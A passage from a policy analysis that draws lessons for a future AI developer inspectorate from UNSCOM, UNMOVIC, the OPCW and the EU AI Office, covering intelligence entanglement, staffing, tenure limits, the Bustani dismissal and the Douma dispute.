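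Butler replied that everything he had approved served disarmament, and that he had not knowingly let any government use UNSCOM for its own ends. Ekéus said in 2002 that the United States and other Council members had pressed the inspectors to collect information outside their mandate, including Saddam's whereabouts, and that he had resisted. Each man's account favors himself, but all three agree that foreign intelligence services worked closely with UNSCOM. They disagree mainly about who knew what, and about when this help became spying.

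It would have been hard to say when that happened, because the Iraqi security units that guarded Saddam also helped to hide weapons documents. An inspector who listened to their radios to find the documents would also learn where Saddam was, which would be useful to a government that wanted to bomb him. A rule that inspectors may collect only what they need for disarmament does not settle what happens to the rest of the recording.

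Direct employment would have prevented only part of this. If UNSCOM had hired its own technicians, American intelligence would have found it harder to place agents among them, though agents could still have applied for the jobs. Hired staff could also have installed borrowed equipment without knowing what was inside it, so UNMOVIC's decision to buy most of its own equipment was as important as its staff contracts.

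UNMOVIC still relied on member states for some of its surveillance and communications. The Americans flew its U-2 surveillance aircraft, so they presumably saw the photographs, although Blix balanced this with a French aircraft and commercial satellite images. A member state also helped provide the encryption for messages between Baghdad and New York. The official review says that the inspectors needed to keep Iraq from reading their messages, but that it was "not so essential" to protect them from the countries with the best code-breakers. That may have been good enough in Iraq, but in inspections of AI developers, those countries would include the companies' home states and those states' main rivals.

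### What the disclosures changed

Iraq's obstruction began years before the newspaper reports, so they did not cause it. Iraq had hidden weapons and documents since 1991, several years before the alleged spying began, and it barred American inspectors for a time in 1997. In 1998 it stopped cooperating. UNSCOM's inspectors left on 16 December, and American and British bombing started within hours. Iraq had accused UNSCOM of espionage for years, partly as an excuse, and the reports gave it evidence for the charge.

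UNSCOM lost more support in the Security Council. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the reports of American spying might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The official review later conceded that UNSCOM's closeness to some governments had created a strong perception that it was under American and, perhaps to a lesser degree, British influence. Amorim's panel advised the Council to employ inspectors directly wherever possible and to let intelligence flow only one way. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* links this advice to the spying reports.

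The Security Council remained divided despite the better staffing rules. China, France and Russia, all permanent members, abstained on resolution 1284. Disarmament Diplomacy's *More Preparations Without Progress for UNMOVIC* (2000) reports that they feared UNMOVIC would repeat the problems they saw in UNSCOM. When Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed Ekéus as the head of UNMOVIC in January 2000, Russia and China objected, and Annan turned to Blix. Ekéus had led UNSCOM in its most productive years, but his link with it had become a disadvantage.

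Some critics thought the new arrangements had just swapped one kind of dependence for another. The Washington Institute argued that resolution 1284 reduced the inspectorate's independence by giving the Council a much larger role in managing it, and that UNMOVIC could succeed only if the Council supported it. UNMOVIC's College of Commissioners met quarterly to advise Blix and review his reports, and the official review says some members still expressed national concerns. The review considers this useful because it gave the permanent members an informal place to comment. It also gave them an early look at what Blix meant to say.

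### UNMOVIC in Iraq

UNMOVIC started inspections on 27 November 2002. By the end of February it had 202 people from 60 countries in Iraq, of whom 84 were inspectors, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). The others included translators, aircrew, guards and office staff. In 111 days the inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which the UN had not inspected before. They visited private houses, universities and presidential palaces as well as factories and military stores, and Iraq let them into all of these places.

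Iraq delayed surveillance flights and tried to have officials present when inspectors questioned its scientists. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports that the inspectors asked for 54 private interviews and got 14. Blix told the Council that Iraq was cooperating well on "process", such as giving inspectors access to sites, but not on "substance". He identified at least 100 questions that Iraq had not answered, many about anthrax and the nerve agent VX.

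The inspectors found some empty chemical munitions and concluded that a missile Iraq had declared, the Al Samoud 2, could fly farther than permitted. Blix also consulted a panel of specialists from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States about the missile. This was a sensible way to use national experts openly, since none of them worked for UNMOVIC and no single government could determine the result. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. When the inspectors left, 50 of the 75 that Iraq had declared as deployed had been destroyed.

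American officials put pressure on Blix from the beginning. In April 2002 the Washington Post reported that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had asked the CIA to examine Blix's record at the IAEA. That autumn, Blix later wrote, Vice President Dick Cheney told him that the United States would not hesitate to discredit the inspections. American officials also wanted him to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for questioning. Blix was reluctant, and Findlay doubts that it would have worked, because the scientists would still have feared the regime.

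About a dozen countries also gave the inspectors intelligence about sites to search. Blix told the Council on 7 March, in the United Nations text of his statement, that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. The official review quotes his advice on dealing with governments, which was to "listen to advice, but ignore pressure".

Iraq was also dissatisfied with Blix. In January 2003 Saddam accused the UN inspectors of intelligence work, so employing them directly had not ended that charge. The same month, Blix told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, a judgment that supporters of the war quoted for weeks. They were less pleased when he reported more Iraqi cooperation in February and March. Blix could be wrong in either direction, but he does not seem to have consistently given the answer that one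 government wanted.

The UN withdrew its international staff on 18 March, and the war began the next day. In June Blix told the Council that the inspectors had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes, apart from the Al Samoud 2. He added that the inspections had not shortened the long list of missing items, but that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" just because nobody had accounted for it.

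### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to look for the weapons. The group could question captured officials and had relatively free access to the country for more than six times as long as UNMOVIC, according to the Arms Control Association. In its final report of September 2004, it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them. It found some old chemical munitions, but no stocks of biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. It also concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his capabilities once the UN lifted its sanctions.

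In June 2003, Blix still thought that banned items might exist in Iraq, and he could not tell whether Iraq had destroyed the missing ones or hidden them well. His report left both possibilities open, so it was not a finding of disarmament. Findlay claims more than Blix did in saying that UNMOVIC had succeeded in verifying that Iraq was essentially disarmed. The Survey Group's report supports what UNMOVIC found at the sites it visited and Blix's refusal to treat missing paperwork as proof of hidden weapons.

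The Survey Group also complicates the case for international civil servants. Its staff worked for governments that had gone to war over the weapons, and its final report seriously damaged those governments' case. Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy head and by then an adviser to the director of the CIA, was responsible for the report. These officials embarrassed a government they depended on, but outsiders would probably not have believed them if they had announced finding weapons.

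### What else differed

Staffing cannot explain why Iraq let UNMOVIC in. UNMOVIC already employed its own staff in 2000, and Iraq refused to admit them for more than two years. Iraq changed its mind in autumn 2002, with the inspectors' contracts unchanged, when American forces were gathering nearby and the Council was moving towards resolution 1441. That resolution, adopted unanimously on 8 November, threatened serious consequences. UNSCOM also had military threats behind it, but never an invasion force of that size.

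Iraq also had much less to hide from UNMOVIC than from UNSCOM. When UNSCOM arrived, Iraq had thousands of chemical munitions, hidden missiles and a secret biological programme. Most of this had gone by 2002, so the Iraqi government revealed little by opening its buildings. A comparison of how often guards turned inspectors back therefore favours UNMOVIC for reasons unrelated to who paid the inspectors.

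UNMOVIC had more than two years to train people and study its predecessor's files, while UNSCOM had to start almost at once. UNMOVIC also had better detectors and could buy the kind of satellite photographs that only governments had in 1991. Its inspections lasted less than four months, whereas UNSCOM's lasted more than seven years, long enough for quarrels to build up and for intelligence services to establish themselves. Butler's manner as head of UNSCOM offended several governments, while Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, was a lawyer who had led the IAEA for sixteen years.

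The differences left for staffing to explain mostly concern trust. According to the official review, the wide range of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. After 1999, no disclosure comparable to the one about UNSCOM discredited UNMOVIC, and governments that distrusted the United States could quote Blix without seeming to repeat Washington's claims. The lack of such a disclosure may have been partly luck, because three and a half months of inspections left little time for a spy to be discovered. The trust did not extend to the governments that most needed persuading, since the United States and Britain invaded before the inspectors had finished.

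### Did the hired inspectors know less?

The usual objection to UNMOVIC's approach is that hiring for independence and a wide range of nationalities produces a less knowledgeable staff. Former UNSCOM inspectors raised this objection in 2002, and it was partly right. Two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left when Blix drew up his plan, and the rest had to compete with other applicants for the new jobs. UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of the experienced people. A training course of about three weeks could teach a chemist to take samples safely, but not how Iraqi officials had lied about a particular factory in 1994.

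The shortage affected UNMOVIC as soon as it began work. Blix had planned for staff to rotate between inspecting in Iraq and analysing results in New York. But both divisions wanted the same few experienced people, and the review describes a "tug of war" over them. UNMOVIC also struggled to find chemical process engineers, munitions specialists and interpreters who understood technical Arabic.

However, the objection compares UNMOVIC with UNSCOM at its best. Over the years, governments sent less experienced people, and they often called inspectors home before a follow-up visit. The replacements then spent much of their time learning about sites their predecessors already knew. A small group of UNSCOM inspectors stayed for years and became exceptionally good, despite the system of short-term loans of staff. An organisation needs to keep its inspectors if they are to remember what a factory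 looked like on the last visit, and it can more easily keep people it employs itself.

Blix partly addressed this with a roster of specialists who kept their ordinary jobs, took UNMOVIC's training and received a UN contract when they went to Iraq. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had trained 380 people, including 49 of its own headquarters staff. The roster let UNMOVIC use rare skills without paying for them all year round, but specialists who went back to government laboratories still depended on those governments for their careers. A roster would also be attractive to an AI inspectorate, since few people have trained the largest models, but most of those people work for the companies it would inspect.

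There is little sign that UNMOVIC overlooked anything important, but there was also little left to find, so its results don't show how skilled its staff were. Nobody knows whether they would have uncovered a hidden biological programme as UNSCOM did. Their technical work looks competent. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that it had detected anthrax DNA in liquid from two bombs that Iraq had dug up, and that one of its partner laboratories had then identified the genotype.

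UNMOVIC's one-way rule on intelligence may have reduced the information it received, because governments share less when they get nothing in return. This probably made little difference in 2003. Findlay notes that the United States failed to give the inspectors timely and reliable intelligence about hidden weapons, and it later emerged that the United States had no such intelligence.

UNMOVIC never returned to Iraq. It kept a core staff in New York and a roster of trained inspectors for four more years. During that time, France and Russia looked for ways to preserve its skills, while the United States preferred to close it. The Council voted to dissolve it on 29 June 2007, and its staff contracts expired on 10 July. World Politics Review's *U.N.'s Decision to Dissolve UNMOVIC is a Mistake* argued for keeping a small force of inspectors that the UN could expand in a crisis. The Council did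 not create such a force, and the UN lost the inspectors it had spent seven years training.

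## The chemical weapons inspectors of the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a ban that took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states. Its inspectors are international civil servants, and their work is more similar to inspecting an AI developer than any other inspectorate's. Most of the sites they inspect are private chemical plants in states that agreed to inspection by treaty, whereas UNSCOM and UNMOVIC searched a defeated country on the Security Council's orders. The companies they visit, including some in the United States and China, have trade secrets and governments willing to protect them.

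*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) studies the OPCW for lessons about AI agreements. It finds that states have to balance transparency against secrecy, and notes that the United States rejected a way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information. The chemical industry was more accommodating, and its main American trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped test inspection methods during the negotiations.

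Reputable chemical companies do not sell nerve agents, so an inspector can confirm that a pesticide plant makes no weapons without learning how the company keeps its costs down. Inspectors at an AI developer would have to examine the company's main product, which would make its secrets much harder to avoid.

### A routine inspection

Every member state must declare its relevant chemicals and plants each year. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) summarises the rules. Companies report to a national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. Britain's national authority is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

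The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Eleven were at Schedule 1 facilities, which make small amounts of warfare agents for research, medicine or protection. The rest were at three kinds of plant, for which the Convention sets different notice periods and time limits.

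| Kind of plant | What it handles | Minimum notice | Normal time limit | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Weapons ingredients that also have some commercial uses | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk but armies have also used, such as phosgene | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Other organic chemicals in large amounts | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

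The OPCW's own staff choose the plants. They select Schedule 2 plants mainly by risk and the other two kinds at random, with some weight given to geography and to what they know about each site. A government therefore cannot steer them towards its tidiest factory. However, the Convention limits how many Schedule 3 and other chemical plants they may inspect in one state in a year. The limit is 20 or the following number, whichever is lower:

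3 + 0.05 × N

where N is the number of such plants the state has declared. A state with 40 plants can receive five inspections, one for every eight plants, while a state with 1,000 can receive only 20, one for every fifty. The largest chemical industries therefore get the thinnest coverage.

The OPCW sends its list of inspectors to all member states long before any visit, and a state that does not object to a name in writing within 30 days has accepted it. Under the IAEA's model agreement, by contrast, silence does not count as consent. An OPCW member can still remove an inspector later, but not from a team whose visit the OPCW has already announced, which prevents last-minute removals.

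When the team arrives, the plant's staff have up to three hours to explain the site, its safety rules and what they consider confidential. The inspectors then agree a plan, walk through the plant and compare equipment and records with the declaration. They mainly want to know whether the plant makes what the state says it makes, and whether anyone has used it to make more dangerous chemicals.

The company and its government can use managed access to restrict what the inspectors see. The Convention lists the methods in its rules for challenge inspections, which a state can demand at short notice when it suspects another of a violation. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them, or let only one inspector into a particularly sensitive room. In return, it must make every reasonable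 effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way. Companies can ask for similar precautions in routine visits. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the methods would work in a serious dispute.

The host may also limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical, so that the inspectors don't learn what else is in it. This works because the Convention lists dangerous chemicals and chemists have instruments that detect them. AI inspectors have no instrument that can detect whether a training run was dangerous, so they would have to see more.

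Plant staff usually take any samples while the inspectors watch. If they can, the inspectors analyse the samples on site with their own equipment. Otherwise they may send the samples to at least two OPCW-approved laboratories, and the host can keep a portion to test for itself.

Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the inspectors review their preliminary findings with the plant and the national authority. They have ten days to write a factual report, which they send to the state. The state can attach comments, including the company's, but cannot change the text. The Director-General receives the report and comments within 30 days of the inspection, asks the state about anything doubtful, and must tell the Executive Council, the 41 member states that supervise the organisation, if doubts remain. A company can therefore correct mistakes but cannot suppress a finding, whereas AI developers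 often control what their outside evaluators publish.

The OPCW now carries out fewer industry inspections than it used to. According to Diplomat Magazine, it carried out 241 a year around the time of its 3,000th, so the 2025 figure is 17 per cent lower. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports this return to the old level. In March 2026 the then Director-General, Fernando Arias, warned that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several states might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's plan.

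### Protecting the companies' secrets

Each state decides which of the information it gives the OPCW is confidential, and staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work. According to OPCW (2015), all staff must sign secrecy agreements that last throughout their employment and for five years afterwards. If a staff member commits a serious breach, the Director-General can waive their immunity so that a national court can try the case. A special commission settles disputes between states about leaks. But the OPCW is not liable for what its staff reveal, so a company whose valuable process is leaked cannot recover the loss from it.

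Five years is long enough to protect most AI training methods, which go out of date quickly. It would protect model weights less well, because a former inspector who had copied them could do all the damage at once.

Secrecy agreements also offer no protection against hackers. In 2018 the Dutch government caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. Arias reported in March 2026 that the organisation had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since October 2025, and at least one advanced attempt to break into its systems. An AI inspectorate would be an even more attractive target if it kept copies of several developers' records in one building. It could reduce that risk by leaving the records under seal at the developers' sites.

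### The American exceptions

The United States joined the Convention in 1997. The following year, Congress wrote several exceptions into the law implementing it, which is now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

The most far-reaching provision, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the country if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. He needs no one else's agreement. The Convention contains no such exception, so a refusal could be legal under U.S. law and still break the treaty. No president is publicly known to have used this power, but a president would be most tempted to use it when inspectors were about to find something important, which is when other governments would most need the inspection.

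The law also forbids sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. Inspectors can still analyse them on site, and the OPCW has approved some American laboratories. In a dispute, though, other governments would have to trust a test done in the country under suspicion. A similar rule for AI might keep training records and model weights in the home state. That would be a sensible security measure, and inspectors could accept it if they could bring their own analysts and computers to the records.

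When considering whether to object to an inspector, the president must give great weight to concerns that include terrorism, conduct that would be a felony under American law, and a risk to national security or "economic well-being". No court can review his objection. A president could use the economic ground against a chemist who had once worked for a foreign competitor. In AI, the same objection would exclude a large share of qualified inspectors.

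Some of the provisions protect companies from their own government. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. A company can therefore admit the inspectors without worrying that an official escort will fine it for an environmental or safety violation. The government must also pass on the OPCW's notice of a routine inspection to the company within six hours if possible, with the inspectors' names and the reason for choosing the plant. Since the OPCW gives 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant, the company would normally have at least 42 hours to prepare.

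Unless the Convention requires it, inspectors may not examine a company's financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data, or most of its sales data. Chemical inspectors can usually do their job without these data, but AI inspectors could not do theirs under the same rule, because records of training runs and internal tests are research data.

The U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* prohibits any inspection without permission from the U.S. national authority, the State Department. If a company refuses entry, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, the U.S. Code requires the judge to issue the warrant promptly once the government has filed a suitable affidavit. A challenge inspection without the company's consent requires a criminal search warrant, for which the government must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.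 Much of that evidence would have to come from the foreign government that asked for the inspection. If that government had learned of the violation from a spy, it might prefer to drop the matter.

These exceptions have caused little trouble in routine inspections, where the host government usually has nothing to hide. But American negotiators would probably want similar exceptions in any treaty on AI inspections, and China could then demand the same. If both governments could refuse any inspection on security grounds, the inspectors could do their work only when neither government was worried.

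### The seven-year limit

According to OPCW (2003), the member states adopted a regulation in July 1999 that made the OPCW a "non-career organisation", in which staff normally serve no more than seven years in total. The Noblemaire committee had also proposed seven years for higher League officials in 1921. The OPCW's limit covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services, but not support staff.

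Supporters of a limit on how long staff can serve want the OPCW to keep hiring people who know how modern chemical plants work, and to avoid a permanent bureaucracy made up of its first recruits. Turnover also opens posts to more countries, which matters most to states with few nationals on the staff. Without it, they would have to wait for somebody to retire.

The main drawback is lost experience, as the OPCW's work in Syria illustrates. Its inspectors first went there in 2013 to oversee the destruction of the country's chemical weapons. Someone hired that year would normally have had to leave by 2020. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW could visit places that his officials had concealed. In March 2026 it still had more than 100 sites to check and 19 unanswered questions about Syria's declarations, from a list it began in 2014. By then, most of the inspectors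 who first dealt with Assad's officials must have left.

A limit on tenure can also weaken independence, as Paul Mantoux warned at the League. An OPCW inspector's next job is likely to be in a government laboratory, a national authority or a chemical company. The secrecy agreement stops former inspectors from passing on what they learned at a rival's plant, but it does not stop them from taking a job with a company they inspected, or from inspecting it leniently in their last year.

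The member states have repeatedly made exceptions to the seven-year limit. The OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) allowed the Director-General to keep some people beyond the limit until April 2012, as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent". In 2011 the member states extended the measure to April 2016 and described it in the same words. They relaxed the limit again in 2022 so the organisation could keep or rehire people with skills it needed, according to C&EN's *Chemical weapons agency gets budget for year ahead* (2022).

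By 2023 the member states were considering a text, OPCW (2023), which acknowledged that the tenure limit might make it harder for staff to do their work well. Two ambassadors led the talks. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) describes broad support for modest changes. The states agreed to let the Director-General extend the service of up to ten people by a year at a time, for up to three years. They could not agree on rehiring former staff in general, because some delegations feared it would further disadvantage regions that already had few posts. A separate rule already allowed the OPCW to rehire inspectors.

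In March 2025, the Executive Council accepted a policy of wider rehiring, set out in OPCW (2025). The Director-General may open certain posts to former staff, normally after at least three years away. No more than 20 people rehired this way may serve at once, and nobody can return twice. The Council will review the policy in 2027.

So many exceptions suggest that seven years is too short for at least some OPCW specialists, but the small numbers involved suggest that most governments still want the turnover. Under the 2025 compromise, an inspector who joined in 2020 could leave in 2027, return in 2030 and leave for good in 2037, but would have to spend the three years in between working elsewhere, perhaps for a government or company that the OPCW inspects. The inspector could also return only if the Director-General opened a suitable post. One term of ten or twelve years, followed by a period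 in which inspectors could not work for the companies they had inspected, would preserve more experience with fewer conflicts of interest. It would also cost more, since few people would accept such a ban without pay.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the member states renewed it by acclamation until May 2005, but he did not serve the full second term. On 28 February 2002 the American representative criticised his management and asked him to resign, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. He refused. On 21 March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council. The motion failed because it needed the support of two thirds of all the members and received 17 votes in favour and 5 against, with 18 abstentions.

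The United States then called for a special session of all member states. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the states present voted to remove him, but the Convention required only a two-thirds majority of votes cast for or against.

The United States accused Bustani of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency, damaging staff morale, being negligent and betraying the member states' trust. The OPCW later argued that some states had renewed his term only because there was no other candidate, and had hoped he would improve. Bustani has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was making its case for war. John Bolton, the State Department official who led the campaign against him, has denied this and blamed Bustani's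 management.

Both accounts may be partly true, because a government can have a real complaint and also find it convenient. The OPCW had serious financial problems at the time. But the states voted on the charges without an independent hearing, and their decision mentioned only a "lack of confidence" in him.

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also hears staff disputes from other international bodies. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that no staff court could review his dismissal because it was a political decision. It added that he could have tried negotiation or arbitration.

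In July 2003 the Tribunal ruled for Bustani. It held that the head of an organisation is an international civil servant, and that dismissing the head is an administrative act even when the reasons are political. A fixed term protects the head's independence only if the member states cannot end it whenever they like. The Tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the official's defence.

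The OPCW had to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005, minus what it had paid him when he left, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had asked for a million euros in moral damages, which he planned to give to the OPCW's work in developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, and by then his successor had been in office for about a year.

The remedy gave Bustani about three years' pay but did very little to protect the OPCW's independence at the time, because the United States had already got the change it wanted. The OPCW paid the compensation, so the seven states that had voted to keep him helped to fund it.

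The judgment may help his successors more than it helped him. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO*, a Brazilian legal article, treats it as an important step towards the autonomy of international organisations. *Casenote*, another commentary, stresses that the head of an organisation is an employee but also has a wider role. Member states could therefore argue that they must be able to replace a political leader they no longer trust, even if he has done nothing that would justify sacking an ordinary employee. The argument has some force, but it would let a large contributor get a leader dismissed just because it distrusts him.

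A better rule would keep the head in office until an independent panel had heard the charges. This would sometimes leave a bad Director-General in charge for a few more months, but it might have changed the result in 2002, when 43 governments abstained rather than take a side. A panel's findings would have made that harder. ElBaradei kept his job at the IAEA three years later partly because the United States had to find a rival whom others would support, whereas to remove Bustani it only needed enough governments to abstain.

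Bustani also claimed that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The Tribunal did not need to decide whether that was an abuse. By October 2026 the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its 17 million euro contribution for the year, according to an arms expert cited in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The OPCW had already spent its reserve of 8 million euros.

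Sabrina Dallafior, the Swiss diplomat who became Director-General in July, told member states in November that about 20 million euros, a quarter of the budget, had not arrived. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that she asked all divisions to pause their operational work from 1 December. If the October figure still held, the United States owed roughly two thirds of the missing money. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reports her warning that planned operations would stop from 1 January unless the missing money arrived.

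A State Department spokesperson would not discuss specific payments but said Washington valued both the OPCW's mission and the efficient use of its budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026). The Trump administration has cut or delayed money for many UN bodies, so there is no particular reason to think it was punishing the OPCW for a finding. The effect on inspections is the same whatever the motive, and neither permanent contracts nor a staff tribunal can prevent it. An AI inspectorate would be safer with a reserve large enough to cover at least a year of its largest contributor's dues.

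### The Douma dispute

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, in what residents described as a chemical attack by government forces. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response. An OPCW fact-finding team did not reach the town until 21 April. Its task was to establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. By then three permanent members of the Security Council had already acted on the view that one had been used, while Russia, Syria's ally, insisted that rebels had staged the incident.

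In its final report, in March 2019, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. The chemical probably came from two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof and the other on a bed below a hole in a ceiling.

Two inspectors disagreed with how the OPCW had reached this result. In an assessment that leaked in May 2019, Ian Henderson, an engineer, wrote that somebody had more probably placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. If he was right, the attack was probably staged. The other inspector, whom journalists later identified as Brendan Whelan, had worked on the interim report of 2018. In an internal email that WikiLeaks published in November 2019, he complained that a revised draft misrepresented the evidence. He said it overstated the case for chlorine, when the samples contained only traces of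 chlorinated compounds, and left out a discussion of whether the victims' symptoms fitted the gas. The OPCW then published a more cautious interim report than the draft he had criticised, so his complaint may have had some effect.

Arias stood by the final report. The OPCW said that Henderson had not been a member of the team and that his assessment concerned responsibility for the attack, which was outside the team's mandate. It also said that the team did most of its analysis, including work with outside engineers, after Whelan left the organisation in August 2018. Henderson replied in a video statement to a UN meeting that Russia had called in January 2020. He said that the final report contradicted what inspectors had understood after their visit to Douma.

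In February 2020 the OPCW published the results of an inquiry by outside investigators. They found that both men had broken their duty of confidentiality, played smaller parts than they claimed and lacked important evidence. Arias said that the two men were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The inquiry examined the leaks, not whether managers had dealt fairly with the inspectors' objections, so it could not satisfy anyone who believed the managers had been unfair.

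Bustani took the dissenters' side. In October 2020 Russia invited him to address the Security Council about Douma, and Western members led a vote that kept him from speaking. They considered him unqualified to comment on an investigation that took place long after he left, but their vote made it easier for Russia to claim they had something to hide.

Later evidence has strengthened the OPCW's conclusion. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which member states had set up to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders on Douma and killed 43 people. The team also investigated the claim that the scene was staged and found nothing concrete to support it. In January 2026 it attributed an October 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita to a helicopter controlled by the Tiger Forces, the unit it had linked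 to Douma. The weapon was again a yellow pressurised cylinder. This time Syria's new government gave the investigators access and original documents. The Kafr Zeita finding makes it less likely that the Douma attack eighteen months later was staged, though it does not prove what happened there.

Even if the dissenters were wrong about the cylinders, they may have had a reasonable complaint about how managers treated them. An inspector who disagrees with a report needs somewhere to take the disagreement before the report comes out. At the OPCW, the two men went to their managers, and when that failed, the documents ended up with activists and WikiLeaks. Governments that wanted to discredit the investigation could then present an ordinary scientific argument as proof of a cover-up.

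One solution would be to let inspectors attach a signed dissent to the report, as judges do. The three dissents in the Yakimetz case did not stop the International Court of Justice's opinion from taking effect. But governments that receive an inspectorate's reports may be looking for an excuse to reject them, and could press one of their nationals to write a dissent for that purpose. Inspectors might also be less frank in early discussions if any change of mind could later become public.

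It would be safer to send the disagreement first to a small panel of outside specialists from several countries, like the one Blix consulted about Iraq's missiles. The panel would see all the evidence and give written reasons, and the final report would describe the inspectors' disagreement and the panel's answer. In 2018 or early 2019, such a panel could have tested Henderson's Douma calculations against those of the other engineers. Russia would probably still have rejected the result, but other governments would have had more to judge by than an official report and leaked emails.

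## The EU AI Office and the UN scientific panel on AI

No international organisation inspects frontier AI developers yet, but two public bodies already recruit people to judge the developers' models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that offer AI models in the European Union, though most of these companies are based elsewhere. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence reviews research for governments and, unlike the Office, cannot demand anything from companies.

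### The duty of independence in Brussels

The European Union is a supranational organisation, so its law can bind companies directly. The loyalty rule for its staff closely resembles Article 100 of the UN Charter. Under Article 11 of the EU Staff Regulations, officials must act solely in the Union's interest and may not take instructions from any government, authority, organisation or person outside their institution. The ban therefore covers instructions from AI companies as well as governments, and it also applies to contract staff.

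Staff must tell their superiors if a personal interest could affect their work on a case, so that someone else can take it over. They may not hold a financial interest in a company under the Commission's authority if that interest could impair their independence. An engineer who joined from an AI developer might therefore have to sell her shares in it. For two years after leaving, officials must report new jobs to the Commission, which can forbid a job that is related to their recent work and conflicts with the Commission's interests.

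These rules protect staff from outsiders but not from their own superiors. The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency, and the commissioners also negotiate trade with the United States and promote European industry. If they decided to treat an American company leniently to avoid tariffs, an official who followed that decision would not break Article 11.

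The Office also has two tasks that can conflict. It enforces the rules, but the European Commission also describes it as a promoter of AI innovation, with a unit for "Excellence in AI and Robotics". The IAEA combines promotion and inspection too, but it promotes nuclear technology in all its member states, while the Commission wants European companies to catch up with American ones. An American developer could reasonably ask whether the Office will be stricter with it than with Mistral, the leading French developer. The Office could best answer by treating similar cases alike, but it has not enforced the rules for long enough to show that it does.

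### Staff and contracts

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit therefore has at least 20 or so technical staff, about one in seven of the Office's staff, though other units employ some as well. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models.

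The Office has found it hard to grow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. Two early hiring rounds brought in 27 technology specialists. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, a research organisation.

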